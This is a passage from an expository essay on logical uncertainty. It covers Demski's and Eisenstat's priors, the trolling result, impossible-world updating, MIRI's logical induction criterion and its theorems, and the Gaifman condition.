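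No agent can run this process exactly, because no program can tell in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski therefore approximates it. To estimate the credence in A, a computer runs the process repeatedly, ending each run when it gets A or not-A. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time, which increases with every run, and throws away the latest sentence if it finds one. The share of runs that end in A approaches the exact value, because the computer can find any contradiction in a finite time, so runs with an undetected contradiction become rarer. In the example with four sentences, the computer would estimate both credences at about 1/2 until it discovered that A conflicts with not-B. Its estimates would then move towards 3/8 and 5/8.

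If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats the theorem exactly like an unprovable sentence, with a credence that depends on how well it fits the evidence. If the theorem is a generalisation, Demski expects its credence to rise as the agent confirms more instances, though he says that making this precise would take further assumptions.

### Why a good limit is not enough

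Demski's approximation converges to coherent credences, but convergence puts almost no constraint on the credences at any particular time. If the first billion entries in a convergent sequence of credences were replaced with random numbers, the sequence would still converge to the same values. An agent might stop reasoning long before the billionth step, so convergence doesn't ensure that its credences are sensible when it stops.

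*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) criticizes several earlier proposals for considering only the credences an agent reaches in the limit. If an agent has to answer quickly, and 25% of similar mathematical statements have turned out to be true, it should give a credence near 0.25. But its credence in each of these statements will eventually approach 0 or 1, so the 25% makes no difference in a theory that considers only the limit.

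The main example is the first digit of a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, which is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on. Nobody will ever calculate this digit. About 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with a 1, so 30.1% is the reasonable credence that this one does. An agent could give credence 0.99 for the next trillion years and still converge to the limiting credence, which is 0 or 1. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced one attempt to deal with this, a condition called inductive coherence that also constrains the finite approximations to the limit.

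The limit itself can also be unreasonable. Hahn credits Christiano with noticing that Demski's credences don't meet the workshop's 90% requirement. Suppose no axiom constrains which numbers have a property F, and an agent learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have it. Its credence that a given small number has F should be about 0.9, but under Demski's process it is about 0.5. The process in effect tosses a fair coin for each number that comes up, until it has denied F to the permitted 10^99 numbers, after about 2 × 10^99 tosses. It then has to give F to all the remaining numbers. Numbers with short descriptions tend to come up early, while the process is still tossing coins, so the agent expects far too many of them to lack F.

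A later version of Demski's process draws whole theories, rather than single sentences, from the output of random programs. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* sketches an argument, with an admitted gap, that this version lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every possible computer program and favouring short ones.

### Misleading an agent with true theorems

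If a computable agent simply conditions on theorems, its credences may not even converge. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that somebody who chooses which theorems the agent sees can push its credence in an undecided sentence up and down forever without telling it anything false. He calls this "trolling" the agent. The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

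It assumes that a program can compute the agent's credences, that they obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has credence 0, since the agent could not then condition on it. These assumptions are quite weak. An agent can check the logic of "and", "or" and "not" with truth tables if it treats a sentence such as "every number has F" as a single unit. The troll can target any sentence φ whose credence is strictly between 0 and 1.

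To lower the credence in φ, the troll needs a theorem ψ in which the agent's credence given φ is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists. If there were none, the agent's credence given φ would be above 1/2 for every theorem, and so below 1/2 for every sentence whose negation is a theorem. A program could then compute this credence for any sentence and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. But logicians have proved that no program that always halts can answer "yes" for every theorem of Peano arithmetic and "no" for every sentence that Peano arithmetic disproves.

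Suppose the agent's credence in φ is 0.6, and that given φ it considers ψ 50% likely. Its credences are then 0.3 in "φ and ψ", 0.3 in "φ and not-ψ", and 0.4 in not-φ. The troll now proves "φ implies ψ", which is a theorem because ψ is a theorem, even if ψ has nothing to do with φ. Conditioning on it rules out "φ and not-ψ". The remaining credences add up to 0.7, so the agent's credence in φ falls to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the odds on φ halve from 1.5 to 0.75.

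To raise the credence in φ again, the troll finds a theorem χ that the agent considers 50% likely if φ is false, and proves "not-φ implies χ". This removes half of the agent's credence in not-φ, which was about 0.57, and brings its credence in φ back to 0.6. The troll can repeat either trick as often as it likes, because the agent's credences still satisfy the three assumptions after each update. Starting from 0.6, ten downward rounds take the credence in φ to about 0.0015, and twenty upward rounds then take it to about 0.9993.

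If φ has a proof or a disproof, the agent will settle on the right answer once it finds one, but before then the troll can make it almost certain of the wrong answer. If φ has neither, the agent's credence can keep swinging forever.

It is sometimes reasonable to lower a credence in response to an unexpected consequence. Demski mentions the Banach–Tarski paradox. If the axiom of choice is true, one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. Learning this could reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The troll's theorems mislead the agent because they are one-sided. Since ψ is a theorem, both φ and not-φ imply it, but the troll mentions only that φ does. If the agent in the example also considers ψ 50% likely given not-φ, learning that not-φ implies ψ would return its credence in φ to 0.6. A commenter on *All Mathematicians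 are Trollable* suggests that the agent's credence might stay within a limited range if its proof search always found both implications together.

Demski worries less about malicious strangers than about an agent misleading itself by searching for proofs in an unfortunate order. An agent that knew how the theorems were selected could in principle allow for this, just as we would discount a handful of red balls if we knew someone had picked them for their colour, but Demski had not found a good way to model this. He also found that conditioning on "T is provable" instead of on T, which resembles what Garber's agent does with entailments, only changes which sentences the troll can manipulate.

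The agent could revise its credences by some rule other than conditioning. Demski was reluctant to accept this, because he thought an agent should respond to a proof in the way that seemed best to it before it found the proof. Conditioning appears to meet that requirement, and an agent that followed another rule would want to rewrite itself to condition instead.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presented Sam Eisenstat's way to keep conditioning and avoid trolling in January 2018. His random process is almost the same as Demski's. It draws sentences one after another and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones, but it checks only for contradictions that truth tables can reveal. An agent can therefore calculate the resulting credences to any accuracy in finite time.

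The agent treats the random sequence as a model of the order in which it will learn theorems. When the fifth theorem it learns is T, it conditions on the more specific statement "the fifth sentence in the sequence is T" instead of on T itself. Its credence in φ is the probability that φ appears anywhere in the sequence, given the sentences learned so far.

In the example with four sentences, the agent starts with credence 1/2 in each of A and B and treats them as independent. If it then learned that A implies B, ordinary conditioning would leave 1/4 on "A and B" and 1/2 on not-A, so after rescaling, its credence in A would fall to 1/3. Eisenstat's agent instead asks what random draws would come next. A is now left out only if not-A or not-B is drawn too early, so the agent's credence in A is 3/8.

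A troll can't push this credence down indefinitely, because A always has some chance of being the next sentence drawn. If μ(A) is the probability of drawing A, then while A remains undecided, the credence in A stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not-A). In the four-sentence example, these bounds are 1/4 and 3/4. A troll that proves "A implies B" for one long sentence B after another has less and less effect, because each proof lowers the credence in A only through cases where not-B is drawn before A, and any particular long sentence is very unlikely to be drawn that early.

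The credences also converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. For any φ, we can choose a finite list of sentences so likely to come up that φ or its negation will almost certainly appear before anything outside the list. That list has only finitely many truth assignments, so new theorems eventually stop ruling out assignments, and from then on the credence in φ barely moves. If the agent eventually learns every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its credences approach a coherent distribution over the complete and consistent extensions of those axioms.

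This result answers the trolling objection, but the bounds are very wide for long sentences. If μ(φ) and μ(not-φ) are both 2^(−100), a troll might still make the agent almost certain of φ and then almost certain of not-φ. Convergence only guarantees that the large swings will eventually stop. The agent also assumes that theorems arrive by random draws, but neither a troll nor an ordinary proof search produces them that way. It expects to learn whether every sentence is true, including those its axioms can't settle. The construction doesn't make the agent notice that 25% of similar statements have been true. Since the agent uses the same kind of draws as Demski's process, it probably also treats too many simple cases as exceptions to a statistical rule.

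Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, doubt that conditioning can be enough for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. A Bayesian starts with a large collection of complete hypotheses and discards those that conflict with what it observes. An agent much smaller than its world can't store even one complete, accurate hypothesis, so they conclude that it will have to revise its beliefs in ways that don't fit the Bayesian framework.

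### Learning a theorem in impossible worlds

Skipper and Bjerring replace conditioning with a different kind of update for when an agent learns a theorem. They assign a probability to each of the impossible worlds that Hintikka used. The agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Any set of sentences can make up an impossible world, so "A and B" may be false in a world where A and B are both true.

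An agent that reasons for up to *n* steps can add to each impossible world some of the sentences that follow from that world's contents within *n* steps. Each world keeps its probability. Suppose B follows from A in one step. A is true in two worlds, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and B is true only in the second, so the agent has credence 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. Once the agent infers B from A, B is true in both worlds, and the agent's credence in B rises to 0.8.

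Skipper and Bjerring prove that this works in general. If B follows from A in *n* steps, an agent with credence *x* in A can reach a credence of at least *x* in B by reasoning for *n* steps. If a sentence has an *n*-step proof without premises, the agent can become certain of it in *n* steps. They also redefine the agent's credence in A given B as the share of B's probability that lies in worlds where A is also true. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition, so the agent can use it to learn from observation.

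Such an agent is safe from the troll's trick, because learning that φ implies ψ can raise its credence in ψ but can't lower its credence in φ. However, the same rule prevents it from responding to the Banach–Tarski paradox by doubting the axiom of choice. Reasoning only adds sentences to worlds, so it never lowers a credence. If the agent has credence 0.6 in a false claim about a digit of pi and proves it false, it becomes certain of the negation but still has credence 0.6 in the claim. The model would need a further step that removes worlds containing an obvious contradiction, or at least lowers their probability.

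Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what an agent *can* infer, while a theory of rationality should specify what it *should* infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that an agent that drew every conclusion within its reach would fill its mind with trivialities, and that their theory need not specify which inferences to make, just as it need not specify which evidence to collect. This is a reasonable defence for inferences, but the model also doesn't constrain the credences an agent has before it reasons, so the same complaint applies to it as to Good's axioms.

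## How can an agent come to believe theorems before it can prove them?

A rule for updating on proofs leaves open what an agent should believe before it sees a proof. No program can be right about every theorem in advance, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems. But theorems often come in series that are easy to write down, such as the instances of one generalisation, even when their proofs are very long. An agent that has seen proofs of the early theorems in a series could start to trust the later ones. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two conditions under which an agent must eventually do this.

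### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that revises its credences in rounds, which we can call days. The paper's condition concerns quick lists, our name for infinite lists of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps the program takes to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On day n, we look at the agent's credence in the nth sentence. The proofs may get longer much faster than n grows, in which case the agent is far from having a proof of that day's sentence on most days.

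Inductive coherence has three parts:

- The agent's credence in a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a quick list provably implies the next, the agent's credence in the nth sentence on day n settles towards some value.
- Take three quick lists for which the axioms prove, for each n, that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true. The agent's credences in those three sentences on day n add up to a total that tends to 1.

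A short argument shows that the agent comes to believe theorems before it can prove them. If one list is any quick list of theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction forever, then the theorem is the only true sentence among the three nth sentences. The three credences must add up to nearly 1, and the two credences in the contradiction tend to 0, so the agent's credence in the nth theorem on day n tends to 1. A single sentence repeated every day is also a quick list, and Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that the credences approach a coherent limit. They also show that a version of Demski's random process, which draws whole theories from the output of random programs, meets all three conditions.

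However, none of the conditions refers to how often similar statements have been true. For a distant digit of pi, exactly one of the ten statements "this digit is a 0", "this digit is a 1" and so on is true. Credences of 0.1 in each statement add up to 1, but so do credences of 0.91 in "this digit is a 7" and 0.01 in each of the others.

### Credences as prices

In *Logical Induction*, published later the same year, Garrabrant and colleagues derive inductive coherence and many other properties from one condition about bets. They treat the agent's credences as market prices. If its credence in φ is 0.40 today, anyone can buy shares in φ from the agent, or sell shares to it, for 40 cents each. A share is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

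A deductive process runs alongside the market. Each day it adds finitely many theorems to a list and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent can use this list, but it is meant to assign accurate credences to theorems well before they appear on it.

The bets come from traders, which are programs that produce a set of orders for each day n in time polynomial in n. A trader can therefore do more work as the days pass, but it can't finish an exponentially long calculation before it has to trade. A trader that sells a share must pay a dollar if the sentence is true. For example, if φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, a trader that buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so it spends 60 cents in total.

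Most sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so the trader's shares have no definite value. Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. Such a world may still conflict with the axioms in a way that no listed proof has revealed, much like Hintikka's impossible worlds. The trader in the example is up $2.40 in worlds where φ is true and ψ is false, and down $2.60 in worlds where φ is false and ψ is true.

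### Exploitation and the criterion

A trader exploits the agent if the trader's net worth has no upper limit but never falls below some fixed amount. The lower limit must hold on every day and in every plausible world, meaning every world that the deductive process has not yet excluded. Gains count even if they occur in only some of these worlds.

The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the agent's credences. A sequence of credences that meets it is a logical inductor.

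Suppose the agent keeps its credence in 1+1=2 at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From that day on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the agent by gaining 50 cents on each new purchase, without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the agent kept offering those prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever. The agent's credences in φ and ψ must therefore eventually add to at least about 1, even though neither can be proved.

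Garrabrant and colleagues describe the criterion as a weaker form of the classic ban on Dutch books, and it avoids Eells's objection to that ban. A trader program can contain a logical fact that the agent lacks, such as that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and buy shares in it at ten cents. But the trader stops gaining when the calculation appears on the list and the agent's credence rises to 1. An agent can therefore be ignorant of any particular fact and still satisfy the criterion. It violates the criterion only if some efficient method could keep winning money from it forever.

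### Why orders must vary continuously with prices

The agent has to choose prices at which the traders can't win, but the traders' orders depend on the prices, which can make the task impossible. Let χ be the sentence "the agent's credence in χ today is below 0.50". Arithmetic can express χ because a program computes the credences. If the agent prices a share of χ below 50 cents, χ is true and the share is worth a dollar; otherwise, χ is false and the share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share when the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise would win whatever price the agent chose.

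Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring the size of each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader may buy a full share at 49 cents or less and sell a full share at 51 cents or more, but between those prices its order must change gradually from buying to selling. At some price in between, here 50 cents, it does neither, and the agent can choose that price. In effect, traders can observe prices only to finite precision, though each trader can make its own precision arbitrarily fine.

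### How the algorithm sets its prices

For every deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program whose credences meet the criterion. They begin with an agent that faces only one trader. Before the agent sets the day's prices, it knows how the trader would respond to any prices it might set.

One rule for adjusting prices adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If the trader buys 0.7 − p shares at price p, then at a price of 0.4 it buys 0.3 shares, and the rule moves the price to 0.7. The trader buys nothing at 0.7, so the price stays there. If the trader buys one share at any price, the rule raises the price to 1, where the trader can no longer profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind leaves some set of prices unchanged,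 even if the trader deals in many sentences at once. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it gains nothing in any world.

The program can't always compute these prices exactly, so it searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The trader's gains over all days then add up to at most a dollar.

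The algorithm handles all polynomial-time traders by combining them into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, and each day it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, it counts as placing none. Every polynomial-time trader appears in this list, and the algorithm adds the kth trader on day k.

One trader's losses could cancel out another's gains, so the algorithm gives each trader a budget. It makes a copy of trader k for each budget b of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could cost the copy more than b in some plausible world. It then multiplies each copy's orders by 2^(−k−b) and adds the results to form one combined trader. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If some trader exploited the agent, a copy with a large enough budget would gain without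 limit, and so would the combined trader. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader never gains as much as a dollar, so no trader exploits the agent.

The theorems on the list affect prices only through these budgets. Suppose a copy with a budget of $1 buys a share in a sentence for 80 cents. As long as the sentence is false in some plausible world, the copy has 20 cents left to risk. Once the sentence appears on the list of theorems, those worlds are ruled out and the copy has $1.20 to risk. A copy that started with the same budget and sold the share at that price has 80 cents left. Traders that bet on real patterns can therefore bet more, while traders that keep losing have to stop.

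The algorithm doesn't need to understand numbers. It treats each generalisation only as a label, so the theorem prover could equally report that "#92305 or #19666 is true". Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the algorithm forms its credences about all of arithmetic from such reports alone.

### Provability induction

Garrabrant and colleagues call their theorem about belief before proof *provability induction*. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be a quick list of theorems, and let P_n(φ_n) be a logical inductor's credence in φ_n on day n. Then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. If the axioms instead disprove every sentence on the list, P_n(φ_n) approaches 0.

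Suppose the agent's credence in the nth theorem on day n were 0.80 or less on infinitely many days. A trader waits for such a day, buys one share for at most 80 cents, and places no more orders until the theorem is proved. In the meantime, it could be down by as much as 80 cents. Once the theorem is proved, the share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, and the trader has gained at least 20 cents. It then repeats this on the next day the price is that low. After 5,000 rounds it has gained at least $1,000, although its net worth has never been below minus 80 cents. This trader would exploit the agent, so a logical inductor can offer such a low price only finitely many times. The same argument works for a threshold of 0.99, with a gain of at least one cent per round, and for any other threshold below 1.

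The trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so it can buy a full share at 80 cents or less, half a share at 85 cents, and nothing at 90 cents or more. The trader must also run in polynomial time, though a deductive process may be too slow for it to follow day by day. It therefore spends a limited number of steps each day checking whether the process has settled its share, and treats the share as open until the check succeeds. It may notice a proof long after the proof appears, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the price will still be low on infinitely many later days.

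Neither the agent nor the trader needs to know that the sentences are theorems. For every list of sentences that can be generated quickly, true or false, some trader bets on every sentence on it. A trader whose list consists of theorems makes money whenever the agent's price is too low, and so forces the price up. The agent learns a pattern because betting on it has made money.

Provability induction applies directly to prg, the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, because the instances of this claim form a list of theorems that can be generated quickly. A logical inductor's credence in the nth instance on day n therefore approaches 1 as n grows. If the proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, the 20th takes 10^19 days. An agent that trusted the pattern by day 20 would believe the 20th instance about 27 quadrillion years before its proof was finished.

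The agent eventually comes to believe at least two new instances each day, because the odd-numbered instances form one quick list and the even-numbered ones form another. It also comes to believe instance n² by day n. Another theorem, *persistence of knowledge*, ensures that its credences in these instances stay close to 1 on all later days.

This holds even if the generalisation about prg is false. Suppose the program outputs 3 on one enormous input. If we replace that instance in the list with "1+1=2", we again have a quick list of theorems, so the agent's credences in the other instances still approach 1. The agent may also be almost certain of the false instance until the program finishes running on that input. Provability induction does not cover the agent's credence in the generalisation itself.

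Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program that writes the list to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who produced many results without rigorous proofs. They compare the agent's credences to those of G. H. Hardy, who set out to verify Ramanujan's results. After confirming enough of them, Hardy began to trust new ones whose proofs were far beyond him. The agent likewise comes to trust a source of statements because of its record. But provability induction applies only to a source that makes at most finitely many mistakes. If one in ten of Ramanujan's claims were false and Hardy had no quick way to tell which, a credence of about 0.9 in each would be more reasonable.

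### Statements that have to fit together

The agent may be nearly certain that prg(50) is 0, 1 or 2 and have no idea which. Provability induction doesn't apply to "prg(n) is 0", because that statement is true for some inputs and false for others. But the sum of the agent's credences on day n in the three possible outputs of prg(n) must still approach 1 as n grows. If the credences add up to 1.10, a trader can sell one share of each output for $1.10 altogether and will later owe exactly $1, gaining ten cents without having to predict the output.

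Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any linear relation between the truth values of statements in quick lists. Suppose each entry in a list is a group of seven statements, exactly three of which are true. The agent's credence in each statement may rise or fall as it learns other facts, but once n is large enough, its credences on day n in the statements of the nth group will always add up to about 3. This is how the criterion implies inductive coherence, whose third condition is a case with three statements and a total of 1.

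The agent's credence in any single sentence also converges, whatever theorems Demski's troll proves. If the credence kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy a share at 40 cents, sell it at 60 cents, and gain 20 cents on every swing. A logical inductor avoids such endless swings by giving up conditioning as its rule for responding to proofs.

### Distant digits of pi

Some quick lists have no pattern that an efficient program can use. One example is the list of statements "the digit of pi at position Ack(n,n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits soon become infeasible to compute.

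Garrabrant and colleagues call a list of such statements *pseudorandom with frequency p* if the proportion of true statements tends to p in every infinite selection from the list that a program can make efficiently, even if the program uses the agent's own credences. A logical inductor's credence in the nth statement of such a list on day n approaches p. If the distant digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, its credence that any given one is a 7 will be close to 0.1 until a calculation settles the matter.

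Good's weakened axioms allowed an agent to give such a statement a credence of 9/10, but a logical inductor can't do so for long. A trader that sold 100 of these shares at 90 cents would receive $90 and later pay out about $10. A trader can also profit when credences are too low, since it could buy 100 shares at five cents for $5 and get back about $10. The trader keeps no more than one share open at a time, as before, so it never risks much. Provability induction is the special case in which every statement on the list is true, so p is 1.

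The agent falls back on the frequency only when no better method is available. Suppose prg(n) is more likely to be 2 when a second, much faster program outputs 17. A trader can run the faster program first, so the agent's credence has to take that output into account. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem to frequencies that vary from one statement to the next in this way. But their result for pi assumes, without proof, that no efficient method predicts the digits.

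### What the calibration theorems guarantee

An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives credence 0.80 are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something close to this for a logical inductor. Over all the days on which the inductor's credence in the nth statement of a quick list is about 0.80, the proportion of true statements settles at about 0.80, if it settles at all.

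The proportion of true statements may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list made up of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 statements and so on. Each block has its own distant digit of pi, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict the digit should have credence 0.50 in each statement. The tenth block contains a billion statements, nine times as many as all the earlier blocks together. If they are true, at least 90% of the statements so far are true. If the statements in the eleventh block are then false, the proportion falls to 10% or less. The agent's credences were reasonable throughout, but they are far from the proportion of true statements at the end of both blocks.

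For lists like this, the theorem only guarantees that the proportion keeps returning to values near the agent's credence. But if the predictions are far enough apart for a polynomial-time program to work out each answer before the next prediction, the average difference between the agent's credences and the truth tends to zero, even for the list of blocks.

An agent can also be calibrated while ignoring what it knows. For example, it could give credence 0.80 to each of five statements when it knows that four are true and one is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can't do this in the long run. If an efficient rule selects infinitely many statements from a quick list and the proportion of true ones converges, the inductor's average credence in them must approach that proportion. If such a rule picked out the four true statements each time, the average credence in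 them would have to approach 1, so the inductor couldn't keep giving them 0.80.

These theorems apply only to statements that the agent's axioms can prove or disprove. They ensure that its credences in the instances of the generalisation about prg will be accurate on average, but they don't cover the generalisation itself, because the agent will never have a proof or disproof to check its credence against.

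### How long the agent may have to wait

Provability induction does not specify when the agent will start to believe the theorems. If the proofs for prg take 1, 10, 100 days and so on, only seven instances have proofs by day one million. An agent that is nearly certain of the millionth instance on that day is relying on seven confirmed cases, far fewer than have been checked for Goldbach's conjecture.

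The trader in the proof of provability induction also profits extremely slowly. If it buys the third instance on day 3, it gets its dollar on day 100. If it then buys instance 101 on day 101, the proof of that instance arrives on day 10^100, and the proof for its next purchase arrives on about day 10^(10^100). Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes provability induction easy to prove, and they note that cleverer traders could profit much sooner.

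No faster algorithm could remove the problem entirely, because no program can compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which a logical inductor's credence will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. If a program could compute such deadlines, we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One would look for a proof, and the other would look for a margin and a day after the corresponding deadline on which the credence is still outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it is not, a logical inductor's limiting credence in it is below 1, so only the second does. But no program can correctly decide, for every sentence of Peano arithmetic, whether it is a theorem.

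The criterion also allows a logical inductor's credences to be nonsense for any finite period. If we set them all to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit from one bad day. We could do the same on each of the first billion days. The criterion therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that must answer tomorrow.

This is a version of the weakness that Garrabrant and colleagues had criticised in theories of the limit, but logical induction improves on those theories. An agent whose credences only have to converge can forever give each new theorem a foolish credence until its proof arrives. A logical inductor can make this mistake only finitely many times in any one quick list. If the proofs keep getting longer, it stops making the mistake while nearly all of them are still missing. The theorems about logical induction don't specify how many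 days this takes, and they constrain the agent's credence in a single isolated conjecture much less than its credences in a long series.

### Why nobody can use the algorithm directly

The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the traders bet on. With only 100 such sentences, each list may require checking 2^100 combinations. The traders come in an arbitrary order, and all the copies of the thousandth trader together have a weight of only 2^(−1,000). If that trader bets on the pattern we care about, it starts with almost no influence on any price that earlier traders also bet on.

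We also can't direct the algorithm to a particular question. An agent that wanted a better credence in Goldbach's conjecture would have to wait while the algorithm worked on everything else too. Its way of finding new theories is crude, since it just goes through all polynomial-time methods for detecting patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues think it offers a weak answer to the puzzle about Mercury's orbit, because the agent keeps finding new patterns in facts it already has. They don't think this explains how someone like Einstein comes up with a theory.

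Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare them with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods that combine the predictions of many experts. The criterion doesn't depend on limiting the traders to polynomial time. Limiting them to linear time, for example, would give an agent that needed less computation but learned fewer patterns. For a practical version, they suggest choosing a narrow subject, using a small collection of very fast traders, and replacing the exhaustive search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves the prices in small steps. The proofs about logical inductors would not apply to such a program, so only experiments could show whether it learned to respect logical patterns.

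## Can an agent become certain of every true generalisation?

A logical inductor is an agent whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit. As it reasons for longer, its credence in each instance of the generalisation about prg approaches 1, because each instance is a theorem. Its credence in the generalisation itself approaches a limit below 1, as it does for every generalisation that its axioms don't prove, so more time would not make the agent certain.

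### Why a logical inductor keeps some doubt

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this with a trader that starts with a dollar and bets against the generalisation. The trader buys one share of "prg has a bad output" when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, however many shares it buys.

The axioms do not disprove "prg has a bad output", so there is always a plausible world in which the statement is true and every share is worth a dollar. If the agent's credence in the statement tended to 0, the trader would keep buying shares, its net worth in those worlds would grow without limit, and it would exploit the agent. A logical inductor can't be exploited, so its credence in the statement can't tend to 0, and its credence in the generalisation can't tend to 1.

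The amount of doubt depends on how complicated the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence φ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C, the same for every sentence, with these two properties:

- If the axioms don't prove φ, its limiting credence is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).
- If the axioms don't disprove φ, its limiting credence is at least C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

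For a generalisation that a 200-bit program can print, the ceiling on the limiting credence is within 1/2^200 of 1, a gap too small to affect any bet. The floor is just as close to 0, so the theorem allows the limiting credence in a true but underivable generalisation to be almost 1 or almost 0.

An agent may also need to take infinitely many generalisations seriously at once. The axioms of standard set theory, for example, form an infinite list. If an agent gave each axiom a credence of 1/2 and treated them as independent, its credence that the first n were all true would be 1/2^n, which tends to 0 as n grows. A logical inductor avoids this if a program can list the sentences and they are consistent with the agent's axioms. Its limiting credence that the first n are all true then never falls below some fixed positive number, however large n is.

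Solomonoff induction does not have this property. Suppose we list all the sentences of arithmetic and use it to predict their truth values as a sequence of 0s and 1s. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the probability it assigns to the first n Peano axioms all being true would tend to 0 as n grows, so conditioning on more and more of them could give erratic results.

### Bets that never pay

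If prg has no bad output, the trader that bets against the generalisation never collects anything. It counts as exploiting the agent only because, under the criterion, its shares also have value in worlds where prg outputs a 3 on some nonstandard input. The value of a bet therefore depends on what the axioms leave open rather than on what is true of the ordinary numbers. This looks like a fault if we want the agent's beliefs to be about those numbers.

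The obvious repair is to value shares only in the true world. A trader could then buy a share in any true sentence every day its price was 99 cents or less, and gain at least a cent each time. The same strategy would work with any other threshold below a dollar, so the agent's credence in every true sentence of arithmetic would have to tend to 1.

No program can compute credences that tend to 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and to 0 for every false one. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself untrue, and that sentence would be true exactly if it was false. If a program could compute these credences, "from some day on, the credence in sentence x is above 1/2" would be such a formula. So no computable agent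 could meet the repaired criterion. A program can meet the original one because on any day it only has to check the traders' shares against the worlds that the theorems listed so far have not ruled out, without knowing which of those worlds is the true one.

This answers the complaint for arithmetic as a whole, but not for generalisations like the one about prg. In the limit the agent has proved every instance of such a generalisation, so no ordinary number can be a counterexample. It is reasonable to want a rule that removes the remaining doubt.

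### The Gaifman condition

The logician Haim Gaifman introduced such a rule in 1964. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, show that it can be written as a limit. For any property A,

P(for every x, A(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(A(0) and A(1) and ... and A(n)).

Coherence already ensures that the left side is no larger than the right, because the generalisation implies any finite batch of its instances. The Gaifman condition adds that the left side is no smaller. A logical inductor's limiting credences violate this condition. For prg, the right side is 1 and the left side is less than 1. The difference is the credence that the agent assigns to nonstandard structures.

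The Gaifman condition also determines whether an agent can learn a generalisation from experience. Suppose an agent watches a coin, and its initial credence that the first n tosses are all heads tends to 0.1 as n grows. After it has seen n heads in a row, its credence that every toss will be heads is P(all heads)/P(first n heads). If the condition holds, P(all heads) is 0.1, and this credence tends to 1 as n grows. If the condition fails and P(all heads) is only 0.05, the credence tends to 0.5 and never exceeds it, however many heads the agent sees.

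The agent also needs to start with nonzero credence in the generalisation. If it is sure that the tosses are fair and independent, its credence that the first n are all heads is 1/2^n. Its credence in "every toss is heads" is then 0 by the Gaifman condition, and conditioning can never raise it. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatism to give credence 0 to a consistent sentence.

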